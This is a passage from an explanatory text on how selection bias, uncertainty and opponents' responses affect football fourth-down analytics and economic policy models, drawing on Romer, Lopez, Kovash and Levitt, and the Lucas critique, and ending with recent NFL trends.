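On average, fourth-down attempts and third-down plays had almost equal results. After Romer adjusted for the score and the betting odds, the fourth-down attempts came out about 0.04 points worse, equivalent to a success rate one percentage point lower. He also used this result against the idea that coaches kick because they know things the records leave out. He argued that if coaches went for it only when they had good private reasons to expect success, their attempts should have worked far more often than third-down plays did.

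The argument has a gap, because the two success rates can match even when fourth down is harder than third. Suppose that every offence in the invented table succeeds six points less often on fourth down, which gives 54% for the strong and 34% for the weak. Coaches' attempts would then succeed 50% of the time, because most of them come from strong offences. Third-down plays, with equal numbers from both kinds of offence, would also succeed 50% of the time. But an attempt on the average fourth down would succeed only 44% of the time. Romer acknowledged that the comparison was difficult, since teams that go for it may expect to succeed or may have no choice.

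He also checked his values for field position, which might be too high near the opponent's goal line because good teams get there more often. He re-estimated them without the third of games in which bookmakers favoured one side by seven points or more. No value changed by more than 0.08 points, except on a team's own 1- and 2-yard lines. The values near the opponent's goal line rose slightly, but they should have fallen if good teams had been inflating them.

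In a paper for the 2008 American Economic Association meetings, Adams disputed the use of third downs, using a model of runs and passes. The model gave implausibly low success rates deep in a team's own half. For a typical team with one yard to go, its 95% range was 21% to 31% at the team's own 25-yard line but 55% to 78% at its own 45. The model assumed, among other things, that a defence expecting the wrong play is equally vulnerable to a run and a pass. Teams go for it so rarely from their own 25 that real attempts there could hardly test the model's estimate.

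The video-game simulations in the same study come closest to an experiment. Adams set up 535 fourth-down attempts in *Madden NFL 07*, varying the teams, the field position and the distance, and picking the plays at random. He had to call the plays himself because the computer's coaches, like real ones, seldom attempted fourth downs. When the defence lined up to stop short runs, success rates were up to eight percentage points below those for third downs, but the sample was small enough that this gap could have been due to chance. Adams also did not know what data the game used to decide whether a play worked.

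Later models combine data from third and fourth downs. Brill and colleagues fitted a separate success-rate curve for each down, with a shared adjustment for the strength of the two teams. This model predicted held-out fourth-down attempts better than the alternatives they tried. But coaches had chosen to make those attempts too, so the test does not show how well the model predicts the attempts that coaches declined.

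### Choosing to go for it and having to

Economists often deal with this problem with a Heckman selection model, which is designed for cases where results exist only for people who chose to take part. It fits two equations together, one for whether a coach goes for it and one for whether an attempt succeeds, and estimates whether their unexplained parts are correlated. The correlation is positive if coaches who go for it when the recorded facts make that unlikely also succeed more often than those facts predict. This suggests that the coaches had some advantage missing from the records, so the model lowers its estimate of how often teams that kicked would have succeeded by going for it.

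Adams fitted such a model to 11,358 fourth downs, including 1,332 attempts. The correlation was −0.04, too small to distinguish from zero, and the corrected success rates were within about two percentage points of the third-down rates.

In *Correcting for preferential bias in NFL fourth-down decision making*, Daly-Grafstein fitted a more general version to all fourth downs from 2014 to 2021. The correlation was positive when a team had several reasonable options, because better teams go for it more often in the same position. It was negative when the state of the game forced a team to go for it, because worse teams end up in that position more often. Uncorrected success rates are therefore too high for short distances and too low for long ones. These opposite effects may explain why Adams, who estimated a single correlation for all plays, found almost none.

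Sandholtz and colleagues cite Daly-Grafstein as showing that selection makes fourth-down advice too aggressive. This conclusion is consistent with the bias at short distances, where most practical decisions arise, but at long distances the same bias would make the advice too cautious.

Brill and Wyner found an example of unrepresentative data on fourth and 5. Their model gave a 44% chance of success, which seemed too high to them, and nine members of Brill's fantasy football league guessed 36% on average. In the records, teams succeeded 42.7% of the time, close to the 43.4% for third and 5. But the teams that went for it on fourth and 5 were underdogs by an average of 1.7 points. Brill and Wyner adjusted for the betting odds and counted only the first attempt in each drive, because a team that fails does not get another. This raised their estimate to 43.7% for two evenly matched teams. At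 this distance, selection had lowered the recorded success rate by about one percentage point, and the third-down rate was a good substitute for the fourth-down rate.

All of these corrections have limits. Betting odds reflect only the strengths bookmakers know about. A Heckman model can account for an advantage that nobody recorded, but it requires assuming a particular statistical form for the unexplained parts, and Adams cautioned that his results depended on that assumption.

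### Distances rounded to whole yards

One hidden advantage, a shorter actual distance to the first down, turned out to be measurable. The public records give this distance in whole yards, so "fourth and 1" covers everything from an inch to just under two yards. Coaches can see the difference from the sideline. Adams had suspected that this difference mattered a great deal, but had no data to test it.

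*Bigger data, better questions, and a return to fourth down behavior* (Lopez, 2019) used the league's ball-tracking data to measure the exact distances for the 2017 to 2019 seasons. On fourth and 1, teams that went for it typically had 0.70 yards to go, and teams that kicked had 0.98. With only inches to go, teams went for it about 70% of the time and succeeded on 79% of their attempts. At the long end of fourth and 1, they went for it about 30% of the time and succeeded on 55%. Most of the attempts came from short distances, just as most came from strong offences in the invented table, so going for it looked easier than it would have been for the teams that kicked.

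Lopez then repeated a study he had written with a colleague, Yam, which estimated how many more games teams would win if they went for it whenever a fourth-down model advised it. Using exact distances instead of whole yards reduced the estimated gain from 0.35 wins per team per season to 0.22. The average gain per decision fell from 3.8 percentage points of win probability to 2.2 (95% interval 0.6 to 3.4), so about 40% of the apparent benefit came from rounding.

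To try to prevent this kind of error, the earlier study matched each team that kicked with a similar team that went for it, using 17 recorded facts such as the score and the time left. The matching seems to have increased the hidden difference in distance. Among teams that looked unlikely to go for it, those that did were more than half a yard closer to a first down than those that kicked, compared with 0.28 yards across all fourth-and-1 plays. When all the recorded facts favor a kick and the coach still goes for it, the coach probably has a good unrecorded reason, such as a very short distance.

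Romer's figures give a rough idea of which advice still holds for a long fourth and 1, which succeeds 55% of the time. He calculated that going for it on fourth and 1 between the opponent's 35- and 40-yard lines is the better choice if it succeeds more than 39% of the time, a rate that a long fourth and 1 easily exceeds. In a team's own half, he valued going for it at 2.64 points and punting at 2.1, both compared with giving up the ball on the spot, using a success rate of 64%. Going for it therefore needs a success rate of about 64% × 2.1 / 2.64, or 51%, to match punting. A long fourth and 1 only just exceeds that, and the teams that kicked may have had other disadvantages that tracking data do not show.

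The choice of play is another hidden factor. The Philadelphia Eagles have a short-yardage play called the "tush push", in which teammates shove the quarterback forward from behind. Brill and colleagues note that it works much more often than the average fourth-and-1 attempt, so a league-wide success rate is too low for the Eagles and, because it includes their attempts, slightly too high for other teams.

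### How certain the recommendations are

Even without selection, analysts have less data on winning than the number of plays suggests. The plays behind Brill and colleagues' win-probability model came from only 4,101 games, and all the plays in a game share one result. In a separate study, Brill and colleagues measured this effect with an invented game simple enough that they could calculate the true win probability at every moment. The ball moves one step left or right at random, and reaching either end of the field scores a point. The plays from 4,101 such games were only about as informative as half as many plays with independent results. To contain the true win probability 90% of the time, their intervals had to be 6.3 percentage points wide on average, which is more than the gain from making the better choice in most fourth-down decisions.

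To see how this affects real advice, they used a *bootstrap*, which imitates collecting the data again by drawing repeatedly from the existing data. They drew 4,101 games at random from the original 4,101, so some games appeared several times and others not at all. They drew drives within each game the same way. They also adjusted the procedure to widen its intervals, because the ordinary version had made them too narrow in simulations. They created 101 data sets this way, refitted the whole fourth-down model to each, and counted how many of the refitted models gave the original recommendation.

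For the Patriots' fourth and 3 against the Colts, going for it came out ahead in 56% of the models and the field goal in 44%. The 90% interval for the advantage of going for it ran from −4 to +5 percentage points, so the data did not clearly show which choice was better.

Brill and colleagues called a recommendation confident if at least 83% of the models agreed with it, and uncertain if fewer than 67% did. Of all fourth downs from 2018 to 2022, 48% had a confident recommendation and 27% an uncertain one. Even among recommendations worth less than one percentage point, about a fifth were confident. Brill and colleagues suggest that analysts withhold uncertain advice and not blame coaches for ignoring it.

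These percentages measure how much the advice depends on which games happened to be in the data, not the chance that the advice is right. In the invented table, for example, resampling the 100 attempts gives a 90% interval of roughly 48% to 64% around the recorded 56%. That interval happens to include the 50% that would result if every team attempted every chance, but not the 44% for the chances that coaches declined. With 10,000 attempts made under the same habits, the interval shrinks to about 55% to 57% and excludes both, because the extra data makes the estimate more precise only for the kinds of chances coaches chose to attempt.

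The same is true when teams later change their behaviour. If every team in a league always punts, every team also punts in the resampled games. All 101 models would estimate the value of a possession under that policy, and their close agreement would not show what a possession would be worth once teams started going for it. Brill and colleagues say that their intervals understate the uncertainty because they leave out errors in the model itself, including those caused by unrecorded factors such as exact distance.

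However, coaches often kicked even when the study confidently favoured going for it. They went for it in only 49% of those cases, but kicked in 91% of the cases where the study confidently favoured a kick. If they had struggled only with close decisions, they should have done about equally well in both. Some of the apparent mistakes were probably long fourth-and-1s, which looked easier in the records because distances were rounded. But Lopez still found a gain from going for it after correcting for exact distance, so rounding is unlikely to explain all the mistakes.

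## How opponents and the public respond to a new policy

In football, an offence can run with the ball or pass it. A defence that expects a run brings players forward, leaving fewer to cover the receivers. The average gain from a pass in past games therefore depends on how often defences expected a run. If an offence follows advice to pass more, defences have a reason to expect fewer runs, and the old average no longer holds. The transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ then depend on the policy, so the policy improvement theorem no longer guarantees that the advice will help.

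### An invented run-pass game

Suppose the offence picks a run or a pass while the defence prepares for one or the other. The average gains in yards are:

| | Defence guards the run | Defence guards the pass |
|---|---|---|
| Run | 2 | 6 |
| Pass | 9 | 3 |

In past seasons, defences guarded against the run on 70% of plays and against the pass on the other 30%, while offences passed on 20% of plays. In the records, runs therefore averaged 3.2 yards (0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6), passes averaged 7.2 yards (0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3), and all plays together averaged 4.0 yards.

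An analyst with these records would advise passing every time and forecast 7.2 yards per play. That forecast holds as long as defences keep their old habits. But a defence that faces only passes does best to guard against the pass on every play, and the offence then gains 3 yards per play, less than the 4.0 it averaged before. More data would not have helped, because the records correctly describe how passes did against defences that expected runs.

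An *equilibrium* is a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing its own. Let $q$ be the share of plays on which the defence guards the run, and $p$ the share on which the offence passes. The offence has no reason to favour either play when both gain the same:

$$6-4q = 3+6q$$

This gives $q=0.3$, and each play then gains 4.8 yards. The defence has no reason to favour either preparation when both concede the same:

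$$2+7p = 6-3p$$

This gives $p=0.4$, so in equilibrium the offence passes 40% of the time, twice as often as before but far less often than the analyst advised.

| Share of passes | Yards per play if defences keep their habits | Yards per play after the defence's best response |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| 40% | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 7.2 | 3.0 |

The old records correctly showed that offences should pass more, but not how much more. Passing on anywhere from about 29% to 67% of plays gains more than the old average of 4.0 yards, even against the best possible defence. At exactly 40%, the offence averages 4.8 yards whatever the defence does, so it could announce the percentage in advance without losing any yards, as long as it kept each call secret.

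Records from a league already in equilibrium can also mislead. They would show an average gain of 4.8 yards for both runs and passes, and an analyst might conclude that the mix of the two makes no difference. A team that acted on this and ran on every play would soon be gaining 2 yards per run.

### Runs and passes in the NFL

Kovash and Levitt (2009), in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, tested whether real teams are in equilibrium. John von Neumann developed minimax theory for games where one side's gain is the other's loss. It predicts that all the actions a player mixes between should work equally well, and that no action should depend on the one before, since an opponent could exploit the pattern.

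The study covered 127,885 runs and passes from the 2001 to 2005 seasons, excluding fourth downs and the last two minutes of each half. It scored each play by its effect on expected points, compared with the average play from the same down, distance and field position. Passes were worth 0.066 points more than runs, or 0.075 after adjusting for the score, the playing conditions and the two teams.

In the invented game, the difference between a pass and a run is $10q-3$ yards, which depends only on the defence's policy. By that reasoning, the difference in the NFL data means that defences were guarding the run too often and that offences could have gained by passing more. Kovash and Levitt calculated that a team that passed on 70% of its roughly 60 plays a game, instead of 56%, would make 8.4 more passes and score 0.63 more points per game, or about ten more over a season, if defences did not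 react. They called this an upper bound because they expected defences to react.

Kovash and Levitt also found that teams switched between runs and passes too regularly. After a pass, a team was about ten percentage points less likely to pass again than the situation alone would predict, and the tendency was stronger after a play that went badly. They estimated that a defence that exploited this habit could save about one point per game, assuming that knowing the play in advance would halve its average gain.

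The gap in expected points per play between passes and runs later narrowed. Paine (2024), in *Will Passing Still Be King in 2024?*, reports that it was as wide in 2015 as at any time this century but had vanished by 2022, and that passes had only a slight lead in 2023. Paine suggests that teams had finally found the best mix. However, passes made up 57% of plays in 2022, close to the 56% in the earlier study, so offences did not close the gap simply by passing much more than they had twenty years before. Another possible explanation is that defences started guarding the pass more, as in the invented game, but season averages cannot separate this from changes in players or rules. Passes still had a large advantage on early downs in close games, when neither the score nor the clock forces a team's choice.

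### Why extra shots are worth less

An action can become less valuable the more it is used, even if no opponent reacts. A basketball player who shoots ten times a game can choose his ten best chances, but one who shoots twenty times must also take worse ones. A player's efficiency therefore usually falls as his share of the shots rises. Sandholtz and Bornn (2018), in *Markov Decision Processes with Dynamic Transition Probabilities*, trace this idea to the analyst Dean Oliver, who called the relationship a *skill curve*.

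An invented example shows how this can lead to bad advice. A team takes 80 shots a game. Its star takes $u$ of them and averages $1.40-0.02u$ points per shot, while his teammates average 1.00 however often they shoot. At 15 shots, the star averages 1.10 points, so an analyst who compares averages advises giving him five more shots and forecasts a gain of half a point per game. But at 20 shots his average falls to 1.00, and the team's total drops from 81.5 points to 80.

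What matters is the value of one more shot. The star's total is $u(1.40-0.02u)$, so an extra shot adds about

$$1.40-0.04u$$

At 15 shots, an extra shot from him is worth 0.80, less than a teammate's 1.00, so he should shoot less. The best number is 10, where an extra shot from either player is worth the same. His average is then 1.20, so the averages are unequal even at the best allocation. Similarly, if football coaches call passes when conditions favour them, the average pass in the data may be worth more than a run even though an additional pass would not be.

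Sandholtz and Bornn explain that when a basketball team takes more three-point shots, the long shots from behind a marked line, it has to accept worse chances for the additional ones. The team also gives up its worst two-point shots, so the average value of its remaining two-point shots rises.

The Toronto Raptors' shift toward three-point shots is an example of a large change that stayed effective for a whole season. In the 2016–17 season of the National Basketball Association, the main North American league, the Raptors took 30.5% of their shots from three-point range. The next season they took 39.6%. Their average on these shots fell only from 1.10 points to 1.08, and their average on all shots rose from 1.10 to 1.14.

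These figures imply that the Raptors' two-point shots rose in value from about 1.10 points each to about 1.18, which accounts for the whole gain. That fits the idea that they had dropped their worst two-point shots. The figures also imply that both types of shot were worth the same in the first season, so that season's averages gave no reason to expect a gain.

This is weak evidence about how defences respond. It covers one team, picked as an illustration, with no comparison to show what would have happened without the change. Sandholtz and Bornn acknowledge that the results could be explained by new players, existing players getting better or worse, or ordinary variation between seasons. If a team takes about 7,000 shots a season, chance alone could easily move the change in its three-point average by 0.08 points either way, four times the Raptors' drop. The case shows that a big change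 in policy need not fail within a season, but not how much defences adapted.

### Lucas's critique of economic models

Governments mostly deal with people who are not trying to defeat them, but those people also look ahead and act in their own interest. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that this undermined the standard way of choosing economic policies. Economists fitted large systems of equations to past data, which he summarised as

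$$y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta,\varepsilon_t)$$

Here $y_t$ describes the economy in period $t$, $x_t$ contains the government's choices, such as tax rates, and $\varepsilon_t$ is chance. The coefficients $\theta$ come from the data. To evaluate a new policy, economists put different values of $x_t$ into the equations and kept $\theta$ the same.

Lucas objected that $\theta$ reflects the decisions of households and firms about how much to spend, invest and produce. Those decisions depend on what people expect the government to do later. If $\lambda$ stands for the government's policy, in the sense of a rule for setting $x_t$, the equations should be

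$$x_t=G(y_t,\lambda,\eta_t),\qquad y_{t+1}=F(y_t,x_t,\theta(\lambda),\varepsilon_t)$$

where $\eta_t$ is chance variation in the government's choices. A new policy changes $x_t$ directly, and it also changes the coefficients that economists had treated as fixed.

One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the tendency in past data for unemployment to be low and output high when inflation is high. Models fitted to these data implied that a government could permanently raise output by permanently raising inflation. Lucas described an economy that would produce the same data but in which this policy would fail.

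In this economy, sellers work in many separate markets. Each seller sees only the price in his own market, $p_{it}=p_t+z_{it}$, where $p_t$ is the general price level, $z_{it}$ is a local difference and all prices are in logarithms. A seller wants to produce more when his own price is high compared with prices elsewhere, but he cannot tell whether a high price is local or general. He therefore combines what he sees with the general level he expected beforehand, $\bar p_t$. His best estimate of the general level is

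$$(1-w)\,p_{it}+w\,\bar p_t,\qquad w=\frac{\tau^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of local differences and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the general level around its expected value. If extra output is $\beta$ times the gap between his own price and this estimate, averaging over all markets gives total output:

$$y_t=y^*_t+w\beta\,(p_t-\bar p_t)$$

Here $y^*_t$ is normal output. Now let inflation vary around an average of $\pi$ that sellers have come to expect. The expected price level is last period's level plus $\pi$, so

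$$y_t=y^*_t+w\beta\,(\Delta p_t-\pi)$$

where $\Delta p_t$ is actual inflation. Output rises only when inflation is higher than people expected.

Suppose $w\beta$ is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2%. In years when it happened to reach 4%, output was 1% above normal. An economist who fits a line to these data will find a reliable slope of 0.5 and may advise keeping inflation at 4%, forecasting 1% more output every year. But once sellers expect 4%, the extra output is 0.5 × (4 − 4), or zero. The slope can change too. If local and general variation were equally large in the past, $w$ was one half. A more erratic policy that tripled $\sigma^2$ would reduce $w$ to one quarter, so a surprise of the same size would raise output by only half as much.

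The public's response can also make a policy stronger than forecast. Lucas considered a tax credit that refunds part of the cost of new equipment. The leading study of such policies, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every tax change as permanent. But firms that expect a credit to end soon will hurry to invest while it lasts. Lucas took the case of a credit that is typically absent for five years and then available for one. He calculated that it would increase the amount of equipment firms want by about 4.5 times as much as the permanent-credit method predicts. He meant this figure only as a rough guide, and it depends on his assumption that firms adjust fully within a year.

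Lucas accepted that existing models could forecast the next few quarters well. He noted that forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting them for recent errors, which let them follow changes in behaviour but not predict the effects of a new policy.

Lucas also credited earlier economists with the central idea, including Jacob Marschak (1953). Trygve Haavelmo made a related point in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws* (1944). He compared many economic relationships to the link between a car's throttle and its top speed on a flat, dry road, which a driver can rely on until some part of the car changes. In one of his examples, banks raise interest rates whenever they lend more than they take in as savings, which is also when prices are rising. In past data, prices therefore rise along with interest rates, even though higher rates push prices down. This relationship is useless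 for judging a different interest-rate policy because the banks' old policy created it. Households and firms in Haavelmo's example respond to interest rates in the same way throughout, but Lucas added that their way of responding may itself change.

### How large is the effect in practice?

Lucas's algebra shows that coefficients can change with policy, but the changes might be too small to matter. Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, began by noting that several studies had found a change in how the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, set interest rates. By one estimate, it raised them by 0.81 percentage points for each point of inflation between 1960 and 1979, and by 1.53 points between 1987 and 1997. Yet simple equations that predicted output and inflation mainly from their own past values often seemed stable over the same decades.

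Rudebusch simulated economies in which people looked ahead and understood the central bank's policy. Each simulation ran for 30 years under one policy and 30 under another, and he based the differences between policies on estimates of how policy had changed historically. He then fitted the simple backward-looking equations to the results and used a Chow test to check whether separate equations for the two periods fit significantly better than a single one. He repeated this 5,000 times for each combination of economy and policies.

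Every economy where people looked ahead had the effect Lucas described built into it, but the test rarely detected it. The median detection rate was 6%, barely above the 5% expected if nothing had changed, and the highest was 15.8%. Rudebusch also found that the coefficients changed little. When people were mildly forward-looking, the coefficients on past inflation added up to between 0.95 and 0.99 under all six policies he tried.

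With strongly forward-looking people, the sum ranged from 0.72 to 0.90. Rudebusch calls this variation modest, though it is not obviously negligible. If nothing else responded, the total effect of a one-point jump in inflation over all later quarters would be 3.6 points with a sum of 0.72 and 10 points with a sum of 0.90. When he traced such shocks through the complete backward-looking model, including the central bank's reactions, the differences between policies were small.

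Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, replied that the Chow test was poorly suited to detecting whether a new policy had changed an equation's coefficients. The test assumes that the equation's unexplained errors are equally large before and after the policy change. A new policy can also alter the size of those errors, which makes a change in the coefficients harder to detect.

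They also simulated a more drastic change, in which the central bank raised interest rates by only 0.4 points for each point of inflation in the first period and by 1.5 in the second. A response below one point makes borrowing cheaper in real terms as inflation rises, so inflation can persist and people's expectations no longer settle on a single path. Rudebusch's method needed a stable economy, so he had excluded such cases and raised the weakest estimated responses from just over 0.8 to 1.1.

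In Lubik and Surico's simulations, the errors in the output and inflation equations shrank by more than half after the policy change. They compared the standard test with a version that corrected for this:

| Central bank's response to inflation | Equation | Detected by standard test | Detected by corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.4 to 1.5 | Output | 3% | 17% |
| From 0.4 to 1.5 | Inflation | 9% | 45% |
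| From 1.5 to 2.5 | Output | 6% | 16% |
| From 1.5 to 2.5 | Inflation | 10% | 23% |

The samples covered 82 quarters before the change and 61 after it. With 150 quarters on each side, the corrected test detected the larger policy change 78% of the time in the inflation equation but only 12% in the output equation.

Failing to detect a change in behaviour is poor evidence that behaviour stayed the same. In the simulation with the larger change, the variability of inflation fell by two-thirds and a measure of its persistence fell from 0.69 to 0.29, but the standard test missed the break in the inflation equation 91% of the time.

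Lubik and Surico then applied both tests to US data from 1960 to 2005. The standard test found no break in the output or inflation equations, while the corrected one found breaks in both. A further test dated the output break to 1983 and the inflation break to 1981, shortly after the Federal Reserve under Paul Volcker began fighting inflation much harder. The timing fits Lucas's argument, but a break in an equation does not identify its cause. Policy was the only thing that changed in the simulations, whereas the US economy also changed in other ways during those years.

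Lubik and Surico's criticism weakens the evidence from stability tests more than it weakens Rudebusch's finding that coefficients moved little under the policies he tried. Neither study measures how much a government would lose by following a backward-looking model's advice. Rudebusch warns that even a model that stayed roughly stable through past policy changes may be unsuitable for judging a policy outside that experience.

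### When a response is large, fast or negligible

Rudebusch gives two reasons why a real response might be too small to notice. The change in policy may be small, or behaviour may depend only weakly on policy. For a modest change, the two multiply:

$$\Delta\theta\approx\frac{\partial\theta}{\partial\lambda}\,\Delta\lambda$$

If people repeat past habits, the first factor is zero and the old coefficients still hold after any change in policy. The factor grows when the policy affects people strongly. Doubling the sensitivity of spending to interest rates in Rudebusch's simulations raised the highest detection rate from 16% to 45%. Greater foresight does not always increase the effect. Tests found fewer breaks in his most forward-looking economy than in the next most forward-looking one, because output and inflation in the former returned to normal quickly under every policy.

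How quickly people respond to a new policy depends on whether they can see and understand what has changed. In Lucas's example of an immediate response, the government announces a temporary income-tax surcharge. People know it will end, so they keep up their spending, which immediately becomes a larger share of their after-tax income. If a government makes a series of decisions with no announced pattern, people work out the new policy gradually, and economists cannot predict when they will adjust. Lucas concluded that a government can forecast the public's response only to rules that the public understands.

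Football defences can adjust from one play to the next, but they first have to notice a reason to. If an offence that runs 60 plays a game starts passing on 40% of them instead of 20%, it throws about 24 passes instead of 12, which a defence could notice within one game. A new fourth-down policy affects only a few plays per game, so opponents have less to observe and less reason to spend practice time on it. They may also have little room to respond, because they can already see when an offence lines up to go for it and have every reason to stop the play.

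Whether a response reverses the advice depends on how much better the advised choice was than the alternative. On the Patriots' fourth and 3 against the Colts, a field goal would have been the better choice if the defence had cut the chance of success by about seven percentage points. In Romer's example of an attempt from the 2-yard line, defences would have to cut the success rate by more than half before a team should kick.

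## What happened when NFL teams went for it more often

Romer's working paper came out in 2002, but NFL coaches as a group did not change their habits for more than a decade afterwards. Fox Sports counted 463 fourth-down attempts in 1994, 456 in 2004 and 451 in 2014. The league grew from 28 teams to 32 over those years, so attempts per game actually fell. Then they rose quickly:

| Season | Attempts | Attempts per team per game | Success rate |
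|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 463 | 1.03 | 48% |
| 2004 | 456 | 0.89 | 48% |
| 2014 | 451 | 0.88 | 46% |
| 2024 | 766 | 1.41 | 57% |
| 2025 | 886 | 1.63 | 55% |

Teams had already broken the record for fourth-down attempts with a week left in the 2025 season, when Fox Sports' *NFL's fourth-down revolution and new rules lead to record-low punts in 2025* reported 837 attempts and 462 successes. The team figures in the league's final table, *2025 NFL offense downs stats by Team*, add up to 886 attempts and 489 successes. The drop in the success rate from 2024 is small enough to be chance, but the rise since 2014 is too large for that.

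Coaches changed most in situations where they had once kicked by habit. Before the fourth quarter, teams went for it on fourth down from inside their own 40-yard line nine times in 1994 and 67 times in 2024. Punts from inside the opponent's 40 fell from 93 to 15. Some coaches are still becoming more aggressive. At the end of October 2026, *Ben Johnson is going for it on fourth down* (Smith, 2026) reported that the Chicago Bears' coach was going for it even more often than Dan Campbell of the Detroit Lions, who had just tried it from his team's own 24-yard line late in a game.

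Teams therefore behaved differently from how they had in the seasons used to fit the models, which amounts to a test of the models' forecasts. The test was uncontrolled, because teams chose when to become more aggressive, and the rules, players and plays changed at the same time.

### Why success rates are a poor test

It is tempting to reason that if the old advice had gone wrong, fourth-down attempts would have started to fail more often. The overall success rate cannot show this, because it also depends on which attempts teams make. In these invented figures, every kind of attempt becomes harder and the overall rate still goes up:

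| Yards to go | Early attempts | Early successes | Later attempts | Later successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 40 | 26 (65%) | 120 | 72 (60%) |
| Long | 60 | 21 (35%) | 40 | 12 (30%) |
| All | 100 | 47 (47%) | 160 | 84 (53%) |

A model fitted to the early attempts would overestimate the success rate of both short and long attempts by five percentage points. The overall success rate still rises by about the same amount, because most of the later attempts are short.

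The actual mix of fourth-down attempts shifted in more than one direction. On fourth and 1, teams went for it 42% of the time in 2014 and 71% in 2024, which should have raised the overall success rate. They also went for it more often with more yards to go, which should have lowered it, and they went for it earlier in games. A team that is losing with two minutes left has to go for it however many yards it needs, and these attempts were probably a larger share of the total when few coaches went for it by choice.

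In the 2025 season, the state of the game still strongly affected how often teams went for it on fourth down. According to *2025 Offensive and Defensive Fourth Down Conversion Rates*, the six teams with the most attempts all had losing records. The Seattle Seahawks, who won 14 of their 17 games, went for it 12 times all season, while their opponents did so 45 times. Teams with winning records averaged 24 attempts and succeeded on 58% of them. The others averaged 31 and succeeded on 53%. Teams that are behind have more reason to go for it, so these figures don't show that going for it loses games.

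Comparing attempts at a single distance removes part of the problem. On fourth and 1 in the opponent's half, teams went for it 70% of the time in 2014 and succeeded on 64% of their attempts. In 2024 they went for it 88% of the time and succeeded on 72%. That is 18 more attempts per 100 such fourth downs. Even if all 18 had succeeded, and the 70 that coaches would have made anyway had still worked 64% of the time, the overall success rate would have been 71%, just below the actual 72%.

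Lopez's tracking data showed that the fourth-and-1s coaches used to decline tended to be the longer ones, so the additional attempts were probably harder than the old ones. Going for it more often should therefore have lowered the success rate. Unless the distances had become shorter or 2024 was a lucky season, teams must have become better at gaining one yard.

The rising rate suggests that the old estimates were out of date. A model fitted to the 2014 season would have forecast too few successes on fourth and 1 ten years later. Its advice to go for it would still have been right, because the error made going for it look worse than it was.

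The calculation also depends on the values of the positions that follow, $V(s')$, as well as on success rates. Those values could all have changed even if fourth-down attempts succeeded as often as before.

### Kickoffs, kickers and the quarterback push

Some of those values changed for reasons unrelated to fourth-down policy. The NFL introduced a new kickoff rule in 2024 and adjusted it in 2025. Fox Sports reported that the average starting position after a kickoff moved forward by more than five yards over those two years.

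By Romer's estimate, 18 yards of field position are worth about a point, so the extra five yards leave the team that has just scored about 0.28 points worse off on each kickoff. On fourth down at the opponent's 2-yard line, a field goal attempt almost always leads to a kickoff, while going for a touchdown leads to one only about 45% of the time. The new rule therefore lowers the value of kicking by about 0.28 points and the value of going for it by about 0.13, which raises the advantage of going for it from 1.3 points to nearly 1.5. A rule about kickoffs can thus shift advice about fourth downs, though this calculation keeps the rest of Romer's values as they were around 2000.

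Better kickers, by contrast, weakened the case for going for it in some parts of the field. With a week left in the 2025 season, teams had already attempted 105 field goals from at least 55 yards, more than in any earlier season. Kickers had become stronger, and another rule change let teams prepare the kicking balls in advance, which added a few yards to their range. Romer's advice for fourth downs around the opponent's 33-yard line, where a field goal is a kick of about 50 yards, is now too aggressive for a team with a good kicker. Longer range also makes a failed attempt at midfield more damaging, since the opponent needs only one or two first downs to be close enough to kick.

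A model can account for some of this. Brill and colleagues estimate the chance of a field goal from the kicker's quality as well as the distance, so their forecast for a kicker may still be accurate if he improves. When a change in the balls makes every kicker better at once, the improvement is harder to forecast with such a model until it has been trained on new kicks.

Field position also affects the number of attempts. The Augusta Press' *NFL midseason trends* attributed the record pace in 2025 to both better starting positions and bolder coaches. A team that starts five yards farther forward reaches fourth down in places where punting makes less sense, so it will go for it more often even if it makes the same decisions in the same situations. Punts fell from 4.2 per team per game in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 3.5 in 2025, according to NBC Sports' *Punts are at an all-time low*, and this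 decline has the same mixture of causes. Teams replaced some punts with fourth-down attempts and others with long field goals.

The plays themselves also changed. The Eagles' quarterback push, and the version the Buffalo Bills built around their large quarterback Josh Allen, made it easier for those two teams to gain very short distances. PFF's *Identifying the NFL's most and least aggressive teams on fourth down* gives both teams success rates of about 63% on fourth downs of all distances over the 2021 to 2025 seasons. But the Kansas City Chiefs, whose rate PFF links to their coach's game plans, did better at 67%, and the Arizona Cardinals did worse at 47%. The league's season table does not separate pushes from other plays, so we can't tell from it how much of the improvement since 2014 came from pushes.

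### A test with a frozen model

A proper test would use a model that has seen only the old league. Attempts were flat until 2014, so an analyst could fit a model to seasons up to then, change nothing afterwards, and compare its forecasts with the results of, say, the 2018 to 2025 seasons. For any group $g$ of $n_g$ plays, the average error is

$$e_g=\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\left(y_i-\hat V_{\text{old}}(s_i)\right)$$

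where $y_i$ is what happened after play $i$ and $\hat V_{\text{old}}(s_i)$ is the old model's forecast. A forecaster is well calibrated if these errors are close to zero, for instance if teams given a 40% chance of winning do win about 40% of the time.

An average over all plays would be useless here, especially for win probability, since the two teams' chances always average 50%, whatever policies they follow. The test has to look at separate groups of states. First downs at midfield, which often lead to a fourth down, should show more drift than first downs at the opponent's 1-yard line, where most teams score anyway.

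Comparing teams matters even more, because new rules and better kickers affect cautious and aggressive teams alike. Suppose the old model's expected points in later seasons are 0.10 too low for cautious teams and 0.25 too low for aggressive ones. The shared changes could explain 0.10 of the error in each group, and the other 0.15 for aggressive teams would be associated with their style of play. If the errors were the same for both groups, fourth-down policy would be an unlikely cause.

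How often a team goes for it is a poor measure of its aggressiveness, because losing teams go for it more. The Cleveland Browns made 187 attempts in five seasons and the Seahawks only 90, yet PFF found that both teams' decisions agreed with its fourth-down model about 80% of the time. A better measure would compare each decision with what a typical coach from the early seasons would have done in the same situation, using a model of coaches' habits like the one Brill and colleagues built.

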